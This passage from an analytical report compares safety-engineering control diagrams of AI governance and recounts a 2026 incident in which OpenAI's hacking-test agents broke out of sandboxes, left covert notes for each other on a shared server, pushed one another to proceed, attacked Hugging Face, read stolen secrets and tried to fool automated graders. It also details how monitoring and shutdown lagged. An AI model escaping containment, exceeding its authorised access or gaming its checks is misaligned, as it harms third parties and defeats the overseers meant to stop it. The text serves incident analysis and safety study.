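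The European Union has gone further than California in one respect. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, whose duties apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories must send the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The framework must define measurable risk tiers, and the company may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. From 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand information, get access to models and order recalls.

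A recall acts on the model itself, whereas California's penalty only takes money from the developer. But a recall removes a model from the European market, and wouldn't by itself stop staff in California from using it inside the company, which is the situation Carlucci and colleagues studied. European developers and American ones selling in Europe also still choose their own risk tiers, though the AI Office can object. The author's sharpest point therefore holds in a weaker form. Governments can now punish a developer for breaking its promises, and in Europe can act against its model, but the developer still writes most of those promises.

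### Renamed institutes and ageing thresholds

Several of the author's remedies depend on AI Safety Institutes changing from voluntary partners to official examiners of models before release. The US Commerce Department has renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. Britain had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Both still evaluate models, so the proposal remains possible, but the American institute's role of helping industry with voluntary tests is further from that of an examiner than the author assumes. The other national bodies on the list still exist.

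Another of the nine scenarios is about laws that apply above a fixed amount of computing power. The author estimates that better methods make training three or four times as efficient each year. Five years after a model is trained with 10^26 operations, SB 53's threshold, a company could match it with about 4 × 10^23 operations (less than a two-hundredth as many) if the yearly gain is threefold, or about 10^23 if it is fourfold. The law would still cover the newest models, because companies use the computing power they save for more training, but it would not cover smaller companies that catch up later.

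The author wants a standing body that can move such thresholds without a new law. California adopted part of this. Its Department of Technology must advise the legislature on how to refine the law's scope as technology advances, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025). The legislature gets this feedback but must still pass a bill to act on it.

### How much the chapter promises

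The remedies fall into four overlapping phases over 12 years. The plan begins with measurements that need no new law, such as an index of the tasks AI has taken over in each occupation. Rules built on those measurements follow, then changes to institutions and taxes, and finally slow projects such as building chip factories in more countries and setting up an inspection regime for AI infrastructure modelled on nuclear inspections. The phase table lists 23 remedies rather than the stated 22, probably because the stated total counts two forms of indexed income support as one.

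Putting measurement first makes sense, because a government can drop a statistic more easily than a tax or an inspection treaty. But an index that triggers payments automatically becomes a controller in its own right. If it overstates displacement, money goes out when nobody needs it, and if it misses an occupation, workers in that occupation get nothing. Under the proposal, regulators would recalibrate the triggers, which brings back some of the delay that the index was meant to avoid.

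In one passage the author describes the scenarios as possibilities and declines to predict which will happen, but the closing pages promise that if anyone adopts a remedy, the system will respond as the analysis predicts, because the prediction follows from the structure. STPA can't support that promise. It identifies ways harm could occur, and companies and governments can respond to a new rule in ways that no diagram includes.

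### A forum post on Leveson's time lags

A forum post from 2026 named *Engineering a Safer World*, after Leveson's book, covers some of the same ground with a diagram of a few boxes. Its text comes from a talk by Oliver Sourbut of the Future of Life Foundation, according to the Technical AI Safety Conference's *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* (2026). At the British institute in 2024, Sourbut had modelled loss of control, starting from Leveson's general hierarchy. The post's diagram has society at the top, including regulators, courts and insurers, then company leadership, then the company's research and its monitoring of deployed systems, and at the bottom an AI agent and its user. Sourbut calls it a drastic simplification and doesn't work through its control actions one by one.

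Sourbut combines two of Leveson's points, that government is the fallback when companies neglect safety and that standards take years to change, so in a fast-moving industry the fallback is likely to arrive late. The longer chapter's response is rules triggered by a published index. Sourbut instead hopes that AI tools will help societies see further ahead and deliberate better, which is less specific but doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right index in advance.

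Sourbut also includes the ways a capable AI agent can act on any level above it, whether on someone's instructions or in pursuit of a goal nobody intended. It could flood voters with propaganda, lobby a legislature, tamper with the research meant to check it, or copy itself to somewhere the developer's logs don't cover. The larger ccabos diagram treats AI as a product that moves between controllers and never as a controller itself, so it has no box from which an analyst could draw these actions as arrows up to each controller.

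One of his examples doesn't require the AI to be malicious. As companies automate their research, fewer people work on it, so fewer can notice and report problems. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who work on critical safety risks and requires developers to tell those employees about their rights every year. A company that hands most of that work to AI could meet the notice requirement while employing almost no one it covers.

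## Diagrams of public-sector and hospital AI, drawn with more information

The analysts of frontier AI worked from public documents, invented companies or general knowledge. Two analyses of more ordinary software drew on better information. In a Dutch city, researchers questioned officials and read an internal risk assessment. In the United States, two data scientists studied a hospital algorithm whose harm other researchers had already measured.

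### A welfare tool in a Dutch city

Dutch public bodies publish registers of algorithms they use. A 2026 study examined how much of the surrounding control structure a reader could work out from one entry in a city's register. The entry describes Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide whether someone qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that programmers have written to represent the law, rather than learning from data. An outside company, Bizzomate, develops it.

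Eight people took part. Four worked for the city, one of them as Avola's product owner and the others on algorithm governance. Two worked for the municipal ombudsman, who looks into citizens' complaints, and two for campaign groups, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation. The study had five stages:

1. The researchers interviewed the four city employees.
2. They drew a preliminary map from the register entry, the interviews and internal documents, including the city's assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights.
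3. The ombudsman and campaign staff discussed what they wanted from the register.
4. Six of the eight participants marked up large printed copies of the map, with city staff and outsiders in separate workshops. Each person worked alone for 40 minutes before comparing notes.
5. The researchers merged the six maps into one and carried out the STPA themselves.

The city employees supplied the top of the structure. The aldermen commissioned both Avola and the register, and they approve or reject a system before it goes into use. To decide, they rely on the risk assessment results that the product owner and the register team report to them. The aldermen report to the city council, and above the council the map has the interior ministry, the House of Representatives and the Senate. (The last step is doubtful as a control relationship, since the Dutch Senate can reject the House's bills but can't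 give it orders.)

The register mentioned only the city's own complaints procedure, and the campaigners added routes for complaint through the data protection authority, the civil courts, the ombudsman and the EU's AI Act. They also asked who had carried out the risk assessments, whether anyone had repeated them, and whether they still applied to the version of Avola in use.

The ombudsman's staff added the least to the map, mainly youth support organisations and counsellors. They said it didn't match their work, which starts from what happened to a person. One of them called the meeting between citizen and caseworker "the only human connection" on it. But an ombudsman employee also suggested that the personal data Avola checks might be out of date, and the researchers built their main loss scenario on that suggestion.

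### From an out-of-date record to a courtroom

In the scenario, Avola applies its rules correctly to an old record and recommends refusing benefits to someone who is entitled to them. The unsafe control action is that the caseworker approves the recommendation. The city stresses in the register that a caseworker always has the final say. One campaigner pointed out that readers of the register can't see the conditions in which caseworkers use Avola. Caseworkers may be short of time, and those who depart from Avola's advice may have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check, which would make it easier to agree with the software.

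When the citizen complains, the city passes the complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case, according to one interview. Nobody tracks error rates, according to the rights assessment. If one faulty rule leads to ten complaints, ten caseworkers might each correct one decision without anyone noticing the pattern. The city then never asks for a change to the software, and the developer never makes one. The researchers list both omissions as unsafe control actions.

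If the citizen goes to the ombudsman instead, the ombudsman's staff may ask how the programmers turned the law into rules. The rights assessment refers to "legal tests" before deployment but doesn't describe them. A lawsuit would run into the same difficulty, because the register lists the city's two assessments, on rights and on data protection, without their findings. In the rights assessment, the city answered the question on error rates by saying that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The researchers found no sign of rights violations in the document and attributed the thin answers to a lack of expertise or staff.

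*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) identifies hazards from past disasters, including performing the steps of risk management as an end in itself. A "yes" next to an assessment in a register makes this easy, because outsiders can check only that the document exists.

Three of the six unsafe control actions in the published excerpt of the analysis fit the term badly. They describe a citizen, an ombudsman or a campaign group being unable to contest a decision or respond to a complaint. These parties have no authority over the city's decision, so in STPA's usual terms the fault is missing feedback to the city. A better complaints form would help the citizen, but the faulty rule would remain unless someone at the city also had the job of counting complaints.

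The researchers credit the participants with exposing hazards that the register alone would not have shown. That is fair, though some of the most damaging facts came from the rights assessment, which the city let the researchers read. Oddly, no caseworker, benefit claimant or Bizzomate employee took part in the study. Its explanation of why caseworkers defer to Avola therefore rests on research done elsewhere and on a campaigner's suggestion. Interviews with a few caseworkers could have tested it.

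Even so, the researchers could tell controls that the city hadn't published from controls that didn't exist, which Carlucci and colleagues could not do from public documents. The city does have somebody who handles complaints, but nobody tracks errors. In a reconstruction of a frontier developer, both would have appeared as "absent".

### One hundred incidents, seven losses

Analysts use CAST to work backwards from an accident and determine why the control structure allowed it. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, they record each component's safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the circumstances that explain those actions, and the flaws in its process model. They try to find out why an unsafe action looked reasonable at the time, without blaming the person who took it. CAST uses the same type of diagram as STPA, so a company that already has an STPA could begin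 an investigation quickly, as Mylius points out. Investigators have used CAST on the Fukushima nuclear disaster, the Boeing 737 MAX and the 2008 financial crisis.

Matt Walsh and David Schulker, data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, applied it to AI. Before choosing a case, Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, sorted 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. They kept to incidents in which an AI system had caused tangible harm or come close to it. Seven kinds of loss and 14 kinds of hazard covered all 100. The commonest were these:

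| Loss | Where it mostly occurred | Common hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury; damage to property | AI that moves, and some medical decision tools | The system does not keep a minimum distance from something |
| Loss of freedom; loss of income or benefits | Tools that support social, judicial and workplace decisions | The system imposes a penalty or withholds a benefit |

Walsh and Schulker note that neither the losses nor the hazards are unique to AI, since a human driver can also get too close and an official can wrongly refuse a benefit. They expect the differences to lie in the unsafe control actions, the causes and the remedies. Analysts can therefore borrow a list of hazards from older industries and spend their time on how AI causes them. The counts are a poor measure of how common each harm is, because a car crash is much more likely to be recorded in a database than a benefit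 that somebody never received.

### An algorithm that predicted bills

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 124* concerns a programme of extra care for patients with complex health needs. It lists Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, as the developer and an unnamed academic hospital as the user. The programme was expensive, so the hospital needed a way to choose patients. Optum's algorithm learned from past insurance claims to predict what each patient would cost, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need.

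The algorithm automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile of risk and referred those between the 55th and 97th to a doctor. Out of 1,000 patients, software would enroll about 30, a doctor would consider 420, and nobody would consider the other 550.

Cost is a poor guide to need when some people get less care than others. Suppose two patients have the same five chronic illnesses, but one sees specialists regularly and runs up $12,000 in claims, while the other has trouble getting appointments and runs up $7,000. An algorithm that predicts spending perfectly will rank the first patient well above the second, and a hospital that checks the predictions against the next year's bills will find no error.

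Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that the algorithm disproportionately underestimated the needs of Black patients, who were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Walsh and Schulker's diagram has five actors. Patients are at the bottom, and the other four are controllers:

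| Controller | Control action | Part in the loss | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approve or reject the algorithm | Approved one that predicted a poor stand-in for need | Could not see how it worked; no feedback on its results in use |
| Machine learning engineers | Train the algorithm | Chose the stand-in | Limited knowledge of the medical and social context; no better measure available; no feedback on its results in use |
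| Algorithm | Enrol patients or refer them to doctors | Did not enrol some patients with complex needs | Predicted claims and not needs |
| Doctors | Enrol or release patients | Did not enrol some patients with complex needs | Enrolment was partly automatic; they trusted the algorithm; they had similar biases |

The error lasted because doctors, administrators and engineers got no feedback on the algorithm's results in use. Walsh and Schulker suggest tracking how many active chronic conditions enrolled patients have. The hospital would need to compare Black and white patients, because an average for the whole programme would hide the problem. If the enrolled Black patients are sicker than the enrolled white patients, Black patients have had to be sicker to enrol.

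Kroll and colleagues write that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but didn't see that the variable they had chosen concealed it. In STAMP's terms, the developers' process model equated spending with illness, and no feedback they received could have corrected it.

Walsh and Schulker recommend that medical experts and a diverse panel help design and review the algorithm, that the engineers train it to predict something closer to health, and that the hospital publish anonymised results. They also suggest giving the algorithm less authority, such as by having it advise doctors or audit their decisions. They warn that reducing its authority works only if the doctors don't share its bias, which their own table gives reason to doubt.

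The advice to predict something else has the best evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure. This seems to conflict with the statement that the engineers had no better measure available, unless that statement means they had only claims data.

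Because of that work, the cause and a remedy were public in 2019, six years before Walsh and Schulker's analysis, so the case doesn't show that CAST would have found the error on its own. Walsh and Schulker cite no interviews with the people in the diagram, so their explanations of each actor's behaviour are best read as plausible reconstructions. But they had a measured harm with a known immediate cause, which none of the analysts of frontier developers had.

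### The regulators outside the hospital diagram

None of the five actors is a regulator, although two state agencies intervened. On 25 October 2019, as the study came out, New York's financial services superintendent and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They called on the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it, Government Technology reported.

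The diagram also leaves out the outside researchers whose study prompted the letter, so it lacks the one feedback channel that exposed the error. It doesn't show Optum as a company either. The engineers who trained the algorithm appear as a single box beside the hospital's administrators, which hides a limit on the administrators' power. The administrators could refuse to use the product, but a hospital that buys an algorithm usually can't retrain it.

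Walsh and Schulker drew their boundary around the healthcare system, but it could have been wider. For a 2023 report to the Food and Drug Administration, researchers at MIT interviewed fifty people from government agencies, laboratories, healthcare organisations and industry about how diagnostic laboratory data moves around the United States. Using STPA, they found that splitting oversight between agencies had left gaps, and they recommended making someone responsible for those gaps. A year later, the group published a CAST of one harmful event involving laboratory data and listed weak regulation of testing among the causes.

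In 2025, MIT researchers studied software at the Department of Veterans Affairs, including tools that advise clinicians. They identified seven recurring weaknesses, such as late or unused feedback and clinical rules without an owner. The lack of an owner resembles the gap that Carlucci and colleagues found in the rules that limit an AI agent.

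## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test of the diagrams

Walsh and Schulker could start their hospital analysis from a harm that other researchers had measured. Analysts of frontier developers had nothing comparable until July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. In the policy memo *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of its kind.

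A search found no CAST or other STAMP analysis of the incident, so the comparison with the diagrams below does not rely on one. Most of the facts come from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people judge them.

### From a hacking test to another company's servers

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the most its models could do. The models worked as agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, but the agents could fetch software packages from an internal server called Artifactory. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

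According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, then combined leaked credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's software to take over parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. They were looking for the answers to the test. They ran commands on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

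Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and on 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

Some agents had read online that the test also checks whether a model used the intended weakness, so they were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer. OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the agents gained nothing by continuing. In STPA's terms, they were controllers with a wrong process model of how the test was scored.

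### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's accounts give enough detail to sketch the control structure around the test, with the faults in brackets:

```
         LEADERS OF INCIDENT RESPONSE
                     ^
                     |  [did not know of the
                     |   agents' message board]
                     |
     INTERNAL TEAM, ON-CALL RESPONDERS
          |                     ^
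          | stop the run        | security alerts
          | [advised against]   | [no monitor read the
          v                     |  agents' reasoning]
     SANDBOXES, NETWORK RULES, ARTIFACTORY
                     |
                     v
          AGENT <---------> AGENT
             [unplanned messages]
                     |
                     v
       HUGGING FACE [outside the company]
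```

The agents created the message board themselves. OpenAI had meant agents on different tasks to work separately, but they all used the same Artifactory server and began leaving each other notes on it.

| Date | Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent was using the message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | Word of this had not reached the leaders of the July response |
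| 27 June | On-call responders | Agents in an ExploitGym run were passing messages through Artifactory and using it to get around the network | Advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
| 5 July | Incident responders | An intruder had administrator control of Artifactory | Took it offline, removed shared credentials and rebuilt it |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Somebody had attacked Hugging Face | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
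| 19 July | Security staff | Someone was using Artifactory credentials oddly | Began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert |
| 20 July | Both companies | Credentials in the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced | OpenAI told Hugging Face of its suspicion |

The people who responded on 5 July believed the problem was a security hole in a server, and they handled it competently. They closed the hole, told the server's manufacturer, and let cybersecurity testing resume on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents got back onto the internet by a different route. Anyone who had considered the May observation, the June alert and the July outage together might have concluded that the agents would look for another hole. The Dutch welfare office had the same weakness, since nobody there added up the complaints.

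OpenAI doesn't explain the advice of 27 June. One plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe things, so when responders traced the alert to ExploitGym, they may have thought the test was working as intended. That would be a reasonable mistake, and an investigator using CAST would want to interview the people who made it. OpenAI has published technical lessons and is reviewing its response procedures separately. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour, not the staff's.

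The agents' written reasoning was feedback that would have settled the matter. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" before carrying on. OpenAI already used monitors to read such reasoning in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but had not turned them on for these evaluations.

Agents also had no good way to report that a task was impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Barrett and colleagues' fictional intelligence agency had a similar fault. Its staff could see that the agent wasn't doing as they asked but had no way to learn why.

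Agents also issued commands on the message board. One agent stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems would be wrong. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. No person had given the second agent any authority over the first.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders only began stopping the runs at 17:37, a late shutdown of the kind that Mylius and Carlucci and colleagues had described. In between, agents running on a different unreleased model used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, and took control of one of the underlying machines. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before the alert.

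Stopping the research model took longer still. OpenAI's staff had reported all work with that family of models shut down by 23 July, but OpenAI halted training and use of the model itself on 25 July. On 29 July staff found one more version and shut it down. A company can fully stop a model only if it knows everywhere the model is running.

### Between the companies, and towards government

For nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, each company held part of the explanation. Hugging Face's investigation found OpenAI's Artifactory address, though OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face noticed it. Files created by OpenAI's agents contained Hugging Face's stolen credentials. The companies put the evidence together on 20 July because OpenAI's staff found the credentials and contacted Hugging Face, which no procedure required them to do.

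Meanwhile, Hugging Face had to defend itself without knowing who was attacking. According to Covino and colleagues, it reported that restrictions on commercial AI models hindered its defence. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that Hugging Face had been reconstructing the attack with its own open-source models. *The five-day gap*, an article for law firms, points out that whom a victim must notify can depend on whether the attacker was a criminal, a state or a laboratory running a test, and that the victim may have to decide whom to notify before it can find out who the attacker was.

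The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a different sequence, stating that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, its own alert on 19 July led it to the connection. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's monitoring, but in both versions nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening.

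Government had no formal channel. Covino and colleagues found no federal duty to report incidents involving internal models, and they think this one probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the California, Illinois and New York laws. The closest fit in SB 53 is the clause on a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to alter their outputs or logs to fool automated graders, but found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. The clause also requires a materially greater catastrophic risk.

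Outsiders depended on what the two companies chose to publish. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted that as of 24 July neither had disclosed the exact date of the attack. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence. Hugging Face had no authority over OpenAI, so he could not require either.

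### How the earlier diagrams compare

| Diagram | The link that failed | The injured party | An outsider's alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | Missing; covers teams building three narrow products | Outside | No path |
| Mylius | Close; a security team spots trouble and lets the agent continue | Outside | No path in the diagram, though he lists outside scrutiny as a source of feedback |
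| Barrett and colleagues | Only in outline; one controller, so no gap between teams | Outside | No path |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Closest; sandboxes, an alert queue, and no named person to pause a model | Outside | No path; its only link to an outsider runs to a regulator |
| The ccabos chapter | Missing; AI never acts as a controller | Inside, without a box of its own | Only as political backlash |
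| The Dutch welfare map | A different kind of system | Inside | Complaints, the ombudsman and the courts |

The scope that each analyst chose weakens these matches. Mylius's security team closely resembles the responders of 27 June, but he excluded pre-deployment work, and OpenAI's agents were in a test. Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent that staff use every day, and took their half-hour delay before human review from OpenAI's account of how it monitors such agents. A reader could easily have assumed that OpenAI monitored its other agents in the same way, but the evaluations did not have that monitoring.

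The row for pausing a model listed no controller. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this was unclear inside the company too, at least for this kind of incident.

None of the company diagrams includes agents that build a channel to each other through a shared server. Barrett and colleagues exclude cases with several AI agents. Carlucci and colleagues include a research set-up in which parallel agents share findings, but the company intends that sharing. Sourbut's forum post comes closest, since the AI agent in his diagram can tamper with the levels above it, as these agents did with OpenAI's research systems, but the diagram has no second company for the agent to attack.

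The better matches are weak evidence of foresight. Carlucci and colleagues worked from about 250 loss scenarios generated by a language model, and a list that long will contain something resembling almost any accident. The warnings of May and June also stand out now because everyone knows what followed. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts its responders handled in those weeks, so outsiders can't tell whether the 27 June alert looked unusual.

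A sounder criticism, which doesn't depend on hindsight, is that every diagram of a single developer places outsiders, including the injured party, beyond the boundary and counts mainly losses to the company or its control over its own systems. Before the incident, an analyst could have asked who would be hurt if an agent got out and how they would reach someone able to stop it. The Dutch map includes those routes largely because campaigners and the ombudsman's staff helped draw it.

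### The controls OpenAI added

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to all training and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

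The most useful change may be that OpenAI now expects staff to justify continuing work after the most severe alerts. Monitors should issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity. If the alert is one of the most severe, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and should pause the work if they can't. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody thought stopping was required.

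If that rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, the pause would have come by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents began reading OpenAI's secrets at 14:43. That assumes the alert would have counted as severe, which is uncertain because it came from an ordinary security tool. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques while studying this incident, so the monitors should do well on it. A page also doesn't guarantee a stop, as the June alert showed.

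On 18 November the company described a fuller set of controls in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported the main ones:

- OpenAI trains research models without live internet access. If one reaches the internet anyway, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
- A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. It also stops the most capable research models' output if Control Room itself becomes unavailable.
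- A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before public release.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Containment had failed again, but this time the company's own monitoring detected it.

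The 35 seconds starts when somebody gives the order. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take about three more in that time, compared with 180 during a half-hour wait for a person to look. In June and July, most of the delay came before any order, while people worked out what they were seeing. The automatic pause addresses that delay for internet access, but the two half-hour periods remain for subtler behaviour.

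The reviews would not have caught the July model, because the first review happens when a model leaves research and OpenAI never meant this one to leave. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* had a similar limit. Most of its requirements applied to deployment, and it extended them to development only for models at its highest level of danger. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, may address this gap. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases.

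These changes supply much of what the diagrams lacked inside the company, including a sensor on evaluations, a presumption in favour of stopping and a tested way to carry out an order to stop. Outsiders can verify little of this. OpenAI says outside parties test its most capable models, but those tests can't show whether an engineer paged at night will halt a colleague's experiment. An outside observer could check that by attending an unannounced drill.

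Information about incidents still passes through the company first. Employees can flag an incident for possible publication, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders. In July OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. EconoTimes reported that California's lawsuit concerns at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments. Both could be true, since most of the 80 may have been minor, but a court may have to establish whether they are. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations.

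The largest remaining gap, and the one that affected Hugging Face, is the handling of warnings from other companies. OpenAI's new escalation procedure starts from an automated monitor or an employee, and its published description gives no role to such warnings. A telephone number alone wouldn't have helped on 13 July, because Hugging Face didn't know whom to call. Covino and colleagues propose a common format for alerts about AI agents, identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, and an exchange through which model and cloud companies would detect and disrupt hostile agents. The exchange looks more useful than the identifiers, because an agent that has escaped through a package server is unlikely to carry one.

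## Levels, actors and links compared

The company diagrams draw a boundary that excludes Hugging Face and, for the most part, governments. The table below compares the published diagrams. Rismani and colleagues studied products that are not frontier AI, but they come first because later analysts built on their use of STPA.

| Diagram | System boundary | Highest controller | Lowest controlled process | Controllers | Evidence used | Government appears? | Feedback to government? |
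|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | Making and using one narrow product | Product teams, clinicians | Dataset, drug dose or picture | 3 at the sepsis data stage | Papers, interviews, expert meetings | No | No |
| Mylius | One AI company | Staff teams | Stores of code and data | About 10 | A published safety case sketch | No | No |
| Barrett and colleagues | One control loop in operation | A human controller | A system that includes AI | 1 | Safety literature, an invented case | Only as a source of rules | No |
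| Carlucci and colleagues, 21-row table | One AI company | Executive safety officer | Code, model weights, company decisions | 15 | Companies' public documents, enacted law | Only as a recipient of reports | Yes, with no named sender |
| Carlucci and colleagues, STPA drawing | One AI company | Safety and security oversight | The codebase | 3 | The same documents | No | No |
| *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System* | The world economy | The "global polity" | Workers, consumers, citizens | 14, or about 25 with sub-units | The author's reasoning, few sources | Yes, by name | Yes, filtered by developers |

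Mylius lists 14 entities, but the count of 10 leaves out four that don't give orders while the agent is in use: the public internet, a file store, a testing team that works only before deployment, and the deployment environment, which contains several of the others. Sourbut's forum sketch is not in the table because it doesn't go through its control actions one by one.

### What falls outside the boundary

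None of these drawings has both a government that can give orders and an AI system that can act on its own. In the one drawing with named governments, AI is a product that passes between companies. In the drawings where an AI agent writes code or runs commands, government is either absent or only receives a report.

The number of control actions hardly changes with the scale of the system. Mylius numbers at least 24 around one research agent, Carlucci and colleagues' table has 21 around one company's coding agent, and the world-economy chapter has 26 for the whole economy. One person or a small team probably can't work through many more, so an analyst who widens the boundary has to cover each part in less detail.

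Detailed diagrams can reveal faults that coarser ones miss. In one of Mylius's unsafe control actions, the company's software wipes the agent's memory between tasks, and the agent gets around this by hiding notes in the company's file store. A similar fault occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left notes for each other on a shared server. An analyst whose diagram covers the world economy with fewer than two control actions per controller would never find this kind of fault.

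Carlucci and colleagues limit their analysis to the company. They define losses from the point of view of the developer and its executives, and treat society as a separate stakeholder one level up. The theft of a model, for example, is a loss of intellectual property for the company, while for society it may mean that the model spreads uncontrolled. They argue that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. This is a sensible way to keep the work manageable, but it means the analysis is based on the company's losses. The losses Mylius lists are also all the company's, although he says a fuller analysis might add others, such as harm to national security.

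Suppose an agent copies the code for a powerful model to a server outside the company. If the analyst draws the system boundary around the company, the hazard is that the agent sends out sensitive data, and the analyst looks for reasons why the security team stopped it late. If the boundary also includes the company that owns the server, another hazard is that an agent is working on machines without their owner's knowledge, and the analyst can notice that nobody has a duty to warn the owner. If the boundary includes a government and all the developers, the hazard is that unknown people have a powerful model. The analyst can then ask why the government let developers set their own security standards, and whether anyone can order the other developers to check for the same weakness. Three careful analysts who chose different boundaries could therefore recommend quite different things after the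 same event.

Competition also moves inside the system boundary when the diagram expands from one company to include its rivals. In a company diagram, a rival's release date is part of the environment, which the designers must plan for but can't change. If managers delay a shutdown because they fear falling behind, the available remedies are internal, such as giving security staff a standing right to stop the agent. When the diagram includes the rivals, a rule that binds all of them becomes a possible remedy.

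The diagrams also have a lower limit, because each shows the model as a single box. Kroll and colleagues warn that this makes a vast number of components, inputs and human choices look like one part. Only Rismani and colleagues include the stage at which people choose the training data, so an analyst tracing a model's behaviour back to that choice would have to start from their diagrams, which show much simpler products.

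### A chain from a government to a model

A search of one large preprint server found no published diagram that runs from a named government (American, European, British or Chinese) through frontier developers to deployed models. The search did not cover the general web or the news, so such a diagram may exist in a thesis or in work by a consultancy or ministry.

Among existing work, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* comes close, with an unbroken chain from the Dutch parliament through a city's aldermen and caseworkers to software in daily use. But the city bought the software and its own staff run it, so it can control how the software is used by giving orders to its employees. A government that regulates a private developer has to work through statutes, penalties and courts.

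Barrett and colleagues also sketch a stack of control loops, with an AI system at the bottom and layers for management, executives, regulators and the legal system above it. They don't analyse the upper layers, except to note how missing rules affect the person operating the system.

An analyst could try to join the top of the world-economy diagram to the bottom of a company diagram, and China might be the easiest place to begin. According to the world-economy chapter, China's internet regulator approves models. That would be a control action on the model itself, so the analyst would only need to add the steps inside the company that follow an approval or refusal. The American evaluation institute in the chapter is harder to connect because it can test a model but cannot issue orders.

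Joining the two diagrams would also test the company diagram. Carlucci and colleagues' row for reporting incidents has no sender. This is one of several blanks in the company diagram, but in the joined diagram it would break the only link for reporting accidents to the state.

### What New York and Illinois have added

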